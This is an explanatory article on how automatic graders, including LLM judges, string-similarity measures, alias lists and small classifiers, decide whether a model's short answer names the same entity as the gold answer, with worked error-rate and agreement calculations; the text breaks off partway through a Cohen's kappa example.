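# Judging whether two answers name the same thing: LLM graders, name variation and record-linkage methods for auditing them

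## What it means for two answers to name the same thing

Many tests of artificial intelligence (AI) ask a model short factual questions and score its replies automatically. Each question has a gold answer, which the test treats as correct, and a candidate answer, which is the model's reply. A grader compares the two and accepts or rejects the candidate, and the model's score is the share of candidates accepted. The grader can be a person, a few lines of code that compare letters, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's answer.

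SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI, is a typical case. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the gold answer "Michio Sugeno". They report that 24.1% of the answers in the set are people and 9.9% are places, so at least a third of the grades depend on a proper name.

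If the correct answer is "Michio Sugeno", replies of "Michio Sugeno" and "Marvin Minsky" are easy to grade. "Sugeno Michio", "M. Sugeno" and "Professor Sugeno" are harder, as is "Michio Sugano", which may be a typing error or somebody else's name. The grader has to detect answer equivalence. Two answers are equivalent if they deserve the same grade for the given question, which usually, but not always, depends on whether the two names denote the same entity.

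### One entity, several names

Record linkage, also called entity resolution or entity matching, is the task of deciding which records, in one file or several, describe the same real entity. The records often share no identity number, so statisticians must decide, as a grader of language models does, whether two differently written names belong to one person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a formal model of record linkage in 1969.

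Researchers have also catalogued why names vary. Borgman and Siegfried (1992) surveyed name-matching programs for an art history project in *Getty's Synoname and Its Cousins* and traced the variation to culture, history, translation, recording habits and error. In *A Comparison of Personal Name Matching*, Christen (2006) separated legitimate variants (Gale, Gail, Gayle), which a matcher should preserve, from errors, which it should correct. A grader often cannot tell the two apart, because "Gail" for "Gayle" may be a misspelling of one woman's name or the correct spelling of another's.

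Typing errors are the most familiar source of name variation. Christen cites a 1964 study in which 80% of spelling errors involved a single character. But in a 1992 study of hospital patients' names, only around 40% of errors were single-character errors, and almost as many consisted of an extra name, initial or title. A language model's answer is probably more likely to differ by an extra word than by a typing error, since a model doesn't use a keyboard but does add middle names and titles.

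Transliteration, writing a name from one script in the letters of another, produces many spellings without any error. Jinfo's *Combat Transcription Errors With Linguistic Identity Matching* lists Huang, Wong, Hwang and Ng among the Latin spellings of the Chinese surname 黃. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) collects 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar registers. In 3.83% of the pairs, one record was in Latin script and the other was not.

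The order of words in a name varies with language and filing convention. Japanese puts the family name first, as in Sugeno Michio, and card indexes do this for everyone. American quiz contests are strict about word order. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which adapts contest rules for grading machine answers, reports that National Academic Quiz Tournaments would refuse a reordered "Martin Luther King", but drops that rule in its own adaptation.

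A partial name omits part of the full name or shortens it to an initial, as "B. R. Ambedkar" does for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) describes a model that answered "Tim Cook" when asked for Apple's chief executive and got no credit, because the only gold answer was "Timothy Donald Cook".

Nicknames and pseudonyms can look nothing like the formal name. Lenin, for example, was the pseudonym of Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov. Name changes are even harder to match. People may change their surnames when they marry, and buildings may change names when they change sponsors. Sun Life Stadium has also been called Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Stadium, Dolphins Stadium and Land Shark Stadium. A grader cannot match Joe Robbie to Sun Life by comparing letters, so it must already have the stadium's history or look it up.

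*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examined 493 answers that people judged correct but that did not match any gold answer verbatim. Two names for one entity explained 9.3% of these failures, and differences in the level of detail, such as "1960" against "July 4, 1960", explained 15.0%. Even a grader with a complete list of aliases would therefore still have to judge how much detail is enough.

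### One name, several entities

The converse problem is that different people share a name. Reuther and Walter (2006), in *Survey on test collections and techniques for personal name matching*, note that a database may hold several entries for one person and one entry for many people. Armstrong (2000), in *An Overview of the Issues Related to the use of Personal Identifiers*, a paper for Statistics Canada, therefore classes names as non-unique identifiers, which help to establish who somebody is but do not guarantee it.

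Smith and colleagues describe two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons whose recorded name is Khalid Mehmood. One has an address in Lahore and a father named Muhammad Khan; the other has an address in Attock and a father named Haji Muhammad. Their national identity numbers also differ. A rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, because the name, country and list matched.

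Transliteration can produce several spellings of one surname, and it can also make different surnames look identical. Jinfo's list, for example, includes the spelling Ng under both 黃 and 吳. A grader that accepts more spelling variants of the same surname will therefore also mistake different surnames for the same one more often.

In a question-answering test, the question helps identify which person a name refers to, as fathers' names and addresses do in a register. A question about who did a certain thing in a certain year normally points to one Khalid Mehmood, so the bare name deserves credit even though two men share it. But extra detail can make an answer wrong. "Khalid Mehmood of Attock" contains the full gold answer, "Khalid Mehmood", yet is wrong if the question was about the man from Lahore.

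### Why sameness depends on the question

"Michelle" is a good enough answer to "What is Barack Obama's wife called?" because the question supplies the surname. It is a poor answer to "Who wrote the memoir *Becoming*?", even though the gold answer to both questions is "Michelle Obama".

An answer can name the right entity and still not answer the question. Si and colleagues found a question that asked for the nickname of Everton Football Club. The gold answer was "the people's club", and a list of aliases included "Everton F. C." as an equivalent, which names the same club but doesn't give its nickname. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, has a similar question that asks for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. The answer "Juan Guzmán" names the right man but only repeats the name given in the question.

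Two answers to a question can both be acceptable without naming the same thing. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues accept both a stadium, "Camping World Stadium", and a city, "Orlando, Florida", as answers to the question of where a certain football game takes place.

Most hard cases concern breadth. Li and colleagues adopt the quiz contests' rule that an answer must be specific enough for its question. "Europe" is too broad for the location of the Eiffel Tower if the gold answer is "France", but it would be acceptable if the question asked for the continent. They also reject "The Late Show" where the gold answer is "The Late Late Show with James Corden", which is a different programme with a very similar name. *Return or Revise?*, a 2026 paper on question answering, uses a judge prompt with a similar general rule, which allows aliases and abbreviations but gives no credit for related entities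 or for broader or narrower answers.

Under that rule, a film and its franchise are different things. Suppose a question asks which film won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 2004, and the gold answer is "The Return of the King". The candidate answer "The Lord of the Rings" names the three-film series, but it could also be a shortened form of the winning film's full title, which begins with those words. The rule does not settle which reading the grader should adopt. In a similar case, Si and colleagues could not agree whether "Rufus", the name of a band, was an acceptable answer when the gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", since Chaka Khan sang in the band.

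### A definition of answer equivalence

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, proposed a definition that builds the question in. Let *q* be a question, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be two answers from a passage of text *c*. Then *a*₂ is a good answer in place of *a*₁ if both of these hold, taking *q* and *c* into account:

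1. *a*₂ contains at least the relevant information in *a*₁ and omits none of it.
2. *a*₂ contains no misleading or excessive superfluous information that is absent from *a*₁.

The relation is asymmetric. One of their questions is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. If the gold answer is "location" and the candidate answer explains that the city lies where several floral regions meet, the candidate improves on the gold answer and earns full credit. If the two answers are swapped, the candidate fails because it omits relevant information.

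Record linkage tests whether two records refer to the same entity. That relation is symmetric, so if Peking is Beijing, then Beijing is Peking. Record-linkage methods can therefore help a grader decide whether two names refer to one entity, but the grader must separately check whether the candidate answer gives as much information as the question requires.

To see whether people could apply the definition, Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples they built from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Raters saw the question, the passage, the gold answer and the candidate answer. They first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, they said whether it would give the person asking at least the same information, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading added. The pair counted as equivalent only if they said it would. Of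 the pairs that were not identical, 55% counted as equivalent.

When an example had several ratings, all the raters agreed in over 88% of cases, and two ratings picked at random agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84.

These raters had a passage to consult and a gold answer to compare with, which made their job easier. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators judged answers to open questions with a search engine, but without knowing which answer was the gold one. They disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), mostly on ambiguous questions, questions with a list of possible answers, and questions whose answer changes over time. Disagreement fell to 8.0% on an older set whose compilers had removed ambiguous and outdated questions. So an LLM judge that disagrees with one human on 8% of answers may be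 doing about as well as a second human would, and its measured agreement depends a good deal on how carefully the questions were written.

### The naming rules in the SimpleQA grader

Few graders work from a formal definition. Most use a prompt with rules and examples. The prompt that Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA, which includes rules on names, has been in use for a long time.

The judge sees the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer, and returns one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Capitals, punctuation, grammar and order do not matter. Four further rules bear on names:

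- The candidate answer needs only the information that the question asks for. If the gold answer gives a television episode by both number and title, either one is enough.
- The judge should forgive omissions that the question makes obvious. "San Francisco" is correct for "San Francisco, California", and "Michelle" is correct for "Michelle Obama".
- The judge should forgive typing errors in a person's name "if it's clearly the same name". For "Hyung Won Chung", who is one of the paper's own authors, the prompt lists "Hyoong Won Choong", "Hyungwon Chung" and "Hyun Won Chung" as acceptable.
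- The candidate answer must not contradict the gold answer. For the Obamas' children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, and so is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan".

The first two rules closely fit the definition of Bulian and colleagues. The rule on typing errors is looser because it depends on the word "clearly". Hyun and Hyung are distinct syllables in Korean, and there may well be a different person named Hyun Won Chung. Given the question, treating the difference as a typing error will usually be right, but the prompt gives the judge no way to detect when it is wrong. The prompt also has no explicit rule for renamed places, transliteration or two people who share a name, so in those cases the judge has only its own knowledge and the general principle that meaning matters.

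Later work has mostly kept these rules. Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions on hedged replies and on numbers, giving each numeric gold answer an acceptable range, but kept the rules on names. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) still uses the original version.

Other graders use different rules. *Judging the Judges* (2024) has its human graders mark every underspecified answer incorrect, such as "December" for "December 20". A grader who applied that rule strictly might reject "Michelle". *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) accepts "different but correct ways of writing a name". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, added a grade of partially correct for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, and their main index counts such answers neither for nor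 against the model. The judge in *Return or Revise?* can label an answer "ambiguous", but the scoring program treats that label as incorrect.

The same reply can be right, half right or wrong depending on whose rules apply. A grader's error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rules defined the correct grades.

### Counting the errors

Once the rules are fixed, a grader can make two kinds of error. It makes a false match when it decides that names for two different entities refer to the same one, and a missed match when it decides that two names for the same entity refer to different ones. In a test whose answers are names, a false match generally gives the model credit it has not earned, and a missed match denies it credit it has earned.

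*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a real comparison between an LLM judge and human graders. The answers concerned legal questions, so most of the judge's mistakes there will not have been about names, but the arithmetic is the same. Per 1,000 answers, the published percentages come to:

| | Truly equivalent | Truly not equivalent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | 612 | 9 (false matches) | 621 |
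| **Grader rejects** | 108 (missed matches) | 271 | 379 |
| **Total** | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

"Truly" here means according to the human graders. Four quantities follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the grader accepts: 612 / 720 = 85.0%.
- Specificity is the share of truly non-equivalent pairs that the grader rejects: 271 / 280 = 96.8%.
- Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are truly equivalent: 612 / 621 = 98.6%.
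- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all pairs that are truly equivalent: 720 / 1,000 = 72.0%.

The judge and the humans agree on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge would give a model a score of 62.1% when it should be 72.0%. Nearly all the judge's errors are rejections of answers the humans accepted. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but underspecified, as in the "Michelle" example.

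The phrase "false match rate" can refer to any of three figures. The nine false matches are 0.9% of all answers, 1.4% of the accepted answers and 3.2% of the answers that the grader should have rejected. A reader who mistakes one figure for another can be off by a factor of more than three.

Precision depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is the share of the tested model's answers that are correct. Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, marks 1,000 answers from a much weaker model that gets only 50 right. It accepts about 42 or 43 of the correct answers and about 31 (3.2%) of the 950 wrong ones. Precision falls from 98.6% to about 58%, and the reported score is about 7.3%, roughly two points above the true 5%, whereas the strong model's reported score was ten points too low.

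## String comparison, alias lists and small trained matchers

Before LLM judges existed, programs graded short answers by comparing letters and words, and many still do. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models. Twelve of them used exact match or token F1, the two simplest methods, which cost nothing to run and give the same grade every time.

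### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match accepts a candidate answer only if it is identical to a gold answer. Programs usually normalise both strings first by converting them to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and stripping punctuation. "MICHIO SUGENO." then matches "Michio Sugeno", but "Sugeno Michio" and "Professor Sugeno" still fail. Li and colleagues reported in their earlier work on CFMatch that "Mt. Everest" also fails to match "Mount Everest". Exact match rarely makes a false match, so nearly all its errors are missed matches.

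Containment is a looser test that accepts any candidate answer containing a gold answer. It accepts "Professor Michio Sugeno" and whole sentences that include the name, but it also wrongly accepts "not Michio Sugeno".

Token F1 measures how many words two answers share. Precision is here the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that also occur in the candidate. The score combines them:

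F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Word order has no effect, so "Sugeno Michio" scores 1.0 against "Michio Sugeno". "Professor Michio Sugeno" scores 0.8. But "M. Sugeno" scores only 0.5, the same as "Michio Kaku", a different person.

To turn the score into a grade, the evaluator has to choose a threshold, and the choice affects how often the grade matches a human's. Li and colleagues graded 1,688 machine answers to ROPES, a reading-comprehension test, by hand and then with token F1. The two grades differed on 303 answers at a threshold of 0.3, on 51 at 0.5 and on 100 at 0.7.

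### Comparing names letter by letter

Statisticians who link census records have long had to deal with misspelled names. Porter and Winkler's *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System* describes a US census follow-up survey in which almost 20% of last names and 25% of first names differed between two records of the same person. Exact comparison would have missed more than 30% of the true matches.

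Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A program builds it up from the beginnings of the strings. Let *e*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of one string and the first *j* characters of the other. Then *e*(*i*, 0) = *i*, *e*(0, *j*) = *j*, and *e*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest of

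- *e*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1,
- *e*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1,
- *e*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if the two latest characters differ.

*Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage* (Yancey, 2005) converts the distance to a similarity between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1.

Edit distance handles typing errors well but word order badly. "Michio Sugano" is one edit from "Michio Sugeno", a similarity of 0.92. "Sugeno Michio" is the same name with the words reordered, but it is ten edits away, a similarity of 0.23. Record-linkage programs avoid this by splitting names into first names, surnames and titles and comparing each part separately.

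Jaro-Winkler similarity is more tolerant of letters in the wrong order. Matthew Jaro published the basic version in 1989, and William Winkler added a bonus for names that begin alike. Take two strings of lengths *m* and *n*, where *n* is the longer. A character is common to both if it occurs in each at positions less than *n*/2 apart (rounded down). Let *c* be the number of common characters, and let *t* be half the number of common characters that are out of order, also rounded down. Then

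Jaro = ⅓ (*c*/*m* + *c*/*n* + (*c* − *t*)/*c*)

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + *p* (1 − Jaro)/10

where *p* is the number of opening characters that agree, up to four. If the strings have no common characters, the similarity is 0.

For "Martha" and the misspelling "Marhta", the calculation runs as follows:

1. Both strings have six letters, and all six are common, so *c* = 6.
2. Two of them, T and H, are out of order, so *t* = 1.
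3. Jaro = ⅓ (6/6 + 6/6 + 5/6) = 0.944.
4. The names share the opening "Mar", so *p* = 3.
5. Jaro-Winkler = 0.944 + 3 × 0.056/10 = 0.961.

Winkler based the bonus on a large study of typing errors for the Chemical Abstracts Service, which found the fewest errors at the start of a word and more towards the end.

Phonetic codes compare how names sound. The best known is Soundex, which indexes surnames in old US census records. Under the rules in the National Archives' *Soundex System*, a code is the surname's first letter followed by three digits. Similar consonants share a digit, such as 1 for B, F, P and V, and 5 for M and N. Vowels, H, W and Y have no digit. Adjacent letters with the same digit count once, and zeros fill any empty places. Smith and Smyth become S-530. But the code always keeps the first letter, so Peking (P-252) and Beijing (B-252) get different codes.

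The table applies all three methods to five pairs of names. The similarities and codes follow from the definitions above.

| Pair | Same name? | Edit similarity | Jaro-Winkler | Soundex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martha, Marhta | Yes, with a typing error | 0.67 | 0.96 | M-630, M-630 |
| Dwayne, Duane | Yes, variant spellings | 0.67 | 0.84 | D-500, D-500 |
| Huang, Wong | Yes, if both stand for 黃 | 0.40 | 0.63 | H-520, W-520 |
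| Michelle, Michael | No | 0.63 | 0.92 | M-240, M-240 |
| Barnes, Anderson | No | 0.25 | 0.75 | B-652, A-536 |

No Jaro-Winkler cutoff gets all five pairs right. A cutoff low enough to accept Dwayne and Duane also accepts Michelle and Michael, and one low enough to accept Huang and Wong accepts every pair in the table. Soundex also wrongly matches Michelle with Michael, and it fails to match Huang with Wong.

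Yancey ran a much larger test on name pairs from the 1990 census. The true pairs were differently spelled names from records that clerks had matched, and the false pairs were random combinations of the same names. Basic Jaro similarity found 42% to 46% of the true pairs, depending on the file, when averaged over cutoffs that accepted at most 0.12% of the random pairs. It found 71% to 73% when averaged over cutoffs that accepted up to 1%. Winkler's bonus improved these figures slightly, and plain edit distance did worse than Jaro-Winkler.

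False matches should be more common in grading than in Yancey's test, because a model's wrong answers are not random names. A model that gets a question about a Japanese engineer wrong will probably name another Japanese engineer. Record linkage can also use other fields, such as dates of birth, and combine several comparisons into one score, while a grader usually has only the name and the question.

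Pseudonyms, renamed places and names in different scripts defeat all these methods, so researchers turned to lists of aliases.

### Adding aliases to the gold answers

Si and colleagues tested in 2021 how far a list of aliases would go. They looked up each gold answer in Freebase, a large database of entities and facts, and added every alias recorded there to the set of acceptable answers. If *A* is the enlarged set and *s* is the candidate answer, the score is

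EM(*s*, *A*) = max EM(*s*, *a*), taken over all *a* in *A*

where EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A candidate answer therefore earns full credit if it matches any name in the set.

They applied this to three question-answering datasets, with answers from a model that copied short passages from Wikipedia. They also took fifty answers from each dataset whose grade had changed from wrong to right and checked by hand whether the new grade was correct.

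| Dataset | Gold answers with known aliases | Acceptable answers per question | Exact-match score | New credits judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.6% | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9 → 36.4 | 48 of 50 |
| TriviaQA | 88.0% | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9 → 54.7 | 50 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 32.2% | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9 → 19.6 | 47 of 50 |

TriviaQA gained the most, 4.8 points, because 93% of its answers are entities. For that dataset, Si and colleagues used the Wikipedia aliases that TriviaQA's creators had already published. In a separate comparison, Freebase aliases raised the TriviaQA score by 2.4 points, about half as much as Wikipedia aliases did, so the gain depends heavily on which alias list the evaluator uses.

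Si and colleagues acknowledged that a list of every possible string would give every model a perfect score. Their hand check addresses this objection fairly well, since only two of the 150 newly credited answers were plainly wrong and two more were debatable. But they checked only answers that had gained credit, so the check does not measure how many correct answers the enlarged lists still missed.

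Aliases did more damage when Si and colleagues used them to find extra training passages. Of 50 such passages for SQuAD, 16 were wrong. In one case, "III" was listed as an alias of "3", so a passage about the APG III plant classification system counted as evidence for a question about how many phyla a study had reclassified. In another, "France" was listed as an alias of "Paris". A long alias list is safest when the candidate answer is short and the question clearly asks for an entity.

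### Small trained classifiers

Researchers then tried training models to judge answer equivalence from examples. Bulian and colleagues used their human ratings to train BEM, a classifier built on the language model BERT, which takes the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer. It worked well on answers like those in its training data and poorly elsewhere. Li and colleagues disagreed with BEM on 702 of the 1,688 ROPES answers. BEM accepted "Wednesday" for "Thursday" and "planet A" for "planet B", probably because BERT represents words with related meanings by similar numbers.

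PEDANTS was an attempt to build something smaller and more consistent, using the rules of human quiz contests. Its developers examined 200 answers on which BEM and human raters disagreed, and looked for rules from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and a 2020 machine question-answering competition that would settle them. They discarded rules that only make sense for human players, such as those on pronunciation, and ended up with seven:

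- Widely recognised aliases and pseudonyms are acceptable.
- Dates and numbers must be exact, unless the question asks for an approximation.
- A less detailed answer is acceptable if it includes the essential information.
- A more detailed answer is acceptable if the additions contradict neither the question nor the gold answer.
- Sharing many words with the gold answer is not enough.
- Irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions are incorrect.
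- A correct answer is acceptable even if the gold list omits it.

PEDANTS applies the rules in two steps. It first estimates the question's type (who, when, where and so on) and which rule is relevant. A second classifier then combines those estimates with the words themselves and with token precision, recall and F1 to accept or reject the answer. All the classifiers are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the sum into a probability.

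One F1 threshold cannot suit every question, because an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one can get the same score. "Joseph Biden" scores 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and "2021" also scores 0.5 against "Jan 20, 2021". PEDANTS can accept "Joseph Biden" by applying the alias rule to a "who" question, and reject "2021" by applying the date rule to a "when" question.

PEDANTS was trained on examples from Bulian and colleagues and on others that GPT-4 wrote and graded, starting from a few handwritten ones. It is therefore partly a compressed LLM judge. It takes up 5 megabytes and graded 10,000 answers in about a minute on an ordinary processor. GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120, but it agreed best with human graders, and Li and colleagues recommended it when cost doesn't matter.

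When an answer contains words outside PEDANTS's training vocabulary, such as "chilly" for "cold", this small program does little more than count shared words. Some answers also need fact-checking. For one *Jeopardy!* clue, contestants had to name the capital that the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about in a 19th-century encyclopaedia entry. The gold answer was "Moscow", but the contest's judges eventually accepted "Saint Petersburg" as well, because it was the capital of Russia for most of Kropotkin's life. Every automatic grader in the study, including GPT-4, got such cases wrong.

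### Errors that all point one way

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (August 2026) measured the errors of the graders that take little compute. They used answers from two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model, to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Two annotators labelled 180 of the answers, and a third person settled disagreements. Excluding refusals and two answers that nobody could settle left 141 answers, of which 115 were correct and 26 wrong.

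| Grader | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers accepted | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 48 of 115 | 0 of 26 | 47.5% |
| Containment | 19 of 115 | 2 of 26 | 69.5% |
| Human labels | – | – | 81.6% |

Exact match thus has a sensitivity of 58% and, on this sample, a specificity of 100%. But 26 wrong answers are too few to establish the specificity. A grader that accepted one wrong answer in ten would have about a 6% chance of rejecting all 26. The correct answers that exact match rejected were paraphrases, names absent from the gold list, and answers to questions whose gold list was partly wrong.

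If exact match cut every model's score by the same proportion, it would still rank the models correctly. It can rank them wrongly when its errors fall unevenly. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right but writes long formal names, so the grader marks 30 of those answers wrong. Model B gets 70 right and answers briefly, and the grader marks only 5 of those wrong. The reported scores are 50 and 65, so the worse model ranks first. These errors add up because they all lower the score, whereas errors in both directions would partly cancel out.

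Feng and colleagues found a real reversal of this kind, though they compared methods of stating confidence rather than models. Each model gave a probability that its answer was correct. Developers often adjust such probabilities using graded examples and keep the adjustment with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The selected adjustments were better than the raw probabilities by 0.239 with exact-match grades, but worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) with human grades on the same answers.

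An exact formula explains the reversal. Let *a* and *b* be two methods, *pₐᵢ* and *p_bᵢ* their probabilities for answer *i*, *sᵢ* the grader's score, *Yᵢ* the human grade and *wᵢ* the answer's weight in the average. Grading errors shift the difference in Brier score between *a* and *b* by

−2 Σ *wᵢ* (*pₐᵢ* − *p_bᵢ*)(*sᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)

where a negative shift favours *a*. In one case the answer was correct, the adjusted method gave it 0.72, and the raw probability was 1.00. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so the error was −1 and the answer's contribution, before weighting, was −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the adjusted method. Every missed match rewards whichever method was less confident in a correct answer. Where both methods gave the same probability, the error has no effect.

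The selected adjustments would seriously harm a system that answers only when it is at least 80% confident. Per 100 answers, they withheld 57.4 more correct ones than the raw probabilities did, and only 7.8 more wrong ones. The evidence from a repeat on new questions was weaker. The human grades again favoured the raw probabilities, but by 0.017, with an interval that included zero. The reversal is well supported in the first sample, but its usual size is still uncertain.

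### Judges that change their minds

An LLM judge can give the same answer different grades on different runs. Feng and colleagues therefore split its error into a systematic part, the average error over many runs, and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging *R* independent runs leaves the systematic part unchanged but divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by √*R*, so four runs halve it.

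When three LLM judges graded another 998 answers twice, their scores changed little, by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge that could give only 0 or 1 changed about 18 grades per 1,000 answers. Changes this small could affect which of two models scores higher, but probably only when their scores are close.

The systematic errors were the bigger problem. On 624 development answers, a judge that used the gold list and graded answers only as right or wrong wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, so, like exact match, it mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. Judges were least consistent when they chose "cannot judge" or a grade between right and wrong. Of the answers that received "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct, so counting that label as a failure adds to the missed matches.

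The 998 answers were also a new test for the older graders. These answers came from EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five earlier systems, including GPT-4. Annotators labelled 400 of them, of which 384 were clearly correct or incorrect. In the table, the lenient error is a grader's average score for incorrect answers, and the strict error is 1 minus its average score for correct answers.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
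|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| LLM judge, right or wrong only | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Half of the sampled answers were ones that EVOUNA labels incorrect, and about 30% of those were actually correct, so strict errors would probably be lower on an ordinary test. BEM and PEDANTS are now mainly of historical interest. Even on this sample, they accepted so many wrong answers that plain containment had a lower average error than either, and their price advantage has shrunk now that two runs of an LLM judge cost about $8 per 10,000 answers.

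Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, accepts any answer that matches the gold list. It checks any other answer against a short note that a language model has compiled from Wikipedia without seeing the answer. This step correctly accepted "Columbus" as the largest city in Ohio, where the gold answer was the outdated "Cleveland". It also accepted a wrong answer about the Beaufort wind scale because the note was loosely worded. On answers that EVOUNA labels correct, the simple right-or-wrong judge did better than FactForm, so the extra step helps mainly when the gold list is incomplete or out of date.

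### Rules first, then a judge

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, also let simple rules settle the easy cases. Part of their benchmark asks models to list every member of a fixed set, such as the parts of the digestive tract. Each of the 1,183 lists has 18 items on average, so the grader has to match one list of names against another. It does so in four steps:

1. A program splits both lists into items, removes bullets and numbering, and deletes duplicates.
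2. It normalises capitals, spaces, trailing punctuation and equivalent character codes, and pairs items that are then identical.
3. An LLM judge sees the remaining candidate items alongside the gold items and marks each candidate true or false. It should accept aliases, abbreviations, translations and small spelling differences, and reject different entities with similar names. If unsure, it must answer false.
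4. The program pairs the accepted candidates with gold items, using each candidate and each gold item at most once.

If *m* is the number of pairs, precision is *m* divided by the number of candidate items, recall is *m* divided by the number of gold items, and F1 combines them as before.

The rules never send exact matches to the judge, so the judge cannot wrongly reject them, and the evaluator pays only for the harder cases. The instruction to answer false when unsure should reduce false matches, but it will also cause more missed matches, so the remaining errors may again be mostly of one type.

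Matching each gold item only once prevents a model from earning credit twice for one entity, for example by listing both "Peking" and "Beijing". But the protocol may have a gap, because the judge's output shows only whether a candidate matches some gold item, not which one. If the program has already matched "Beijing" to its gold item and the judge marks "Peking" true, the program could pair "Peking" with an unrelated unmatched item. Asking the judge to name the gold item would close the gap.

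The program also makes its pairs greedily, one at a time, so an early choice can block a better one later. Porter and Winkler's census software instead chooses the set of pairs with the best total score. When it compares two records of a household with a father, mother, son and daughter, it keeps the four correct pairs and discards the other twelve.

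## How well LLM judges grade short factual answers

An LLM judge's prompt usually contains the rules, a few graded examples, the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer. The judge returns a grade, which a program reads and adds to the score.

Prompts within that pattern vary considerably. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave their judge six examples and the passage the question was about, and asked it for "correct" or "incorrect". Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, gave no examples and asked for only a 1 or 0. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked their judge to identify what the question asks for, check the candidate against each gold answer, list any contradictions, and then give full, partial or no credit with its reasons.

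Most judges cannot look anything up. Pan and colleagues told theirs to accept aliases but not to use outside knowledge, and no judge can fully follow both instructions. Nothing in the name "Agnes Gonxha Bojaxhiu" shows that it refers to Mother Teresa, so a judge that accepts the alias must be using what it learned in training.

### Early results

In one of the first careful tests, in 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues found that automatic judges could reasonably replace string comparison in some cases, but often missed invented details in language models' long answers. They concluded that nothing could yet replace human graders. Wang and colleagues, who compiled the EVOUNA answers the same year, also considered human grading the most reliable method.

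Thakur and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* tested thirteen judges on answers from nine models, using questions on which people rarely disagree. Only the largest judges came close to human grades, and the scores they gave the models could still differ from human scores by up to five points. Smaller judges, and even the simple containment test, ranked the nine models fairly well.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

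Most studies report raw agreement, the share of answers that the judge and a person grade the same way. This figure looks high whenever most answers deserve the same grade. If two graders each accept 80% of answers at random, they will still agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each grade, the share of answers that one grader gives that grade is multiplied by the share that the other grader does, and *p*ₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

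Suppose a judge and a person agree on 92 of 100 answers, and each accepts 80.

1. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers.
2. By chance, both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.
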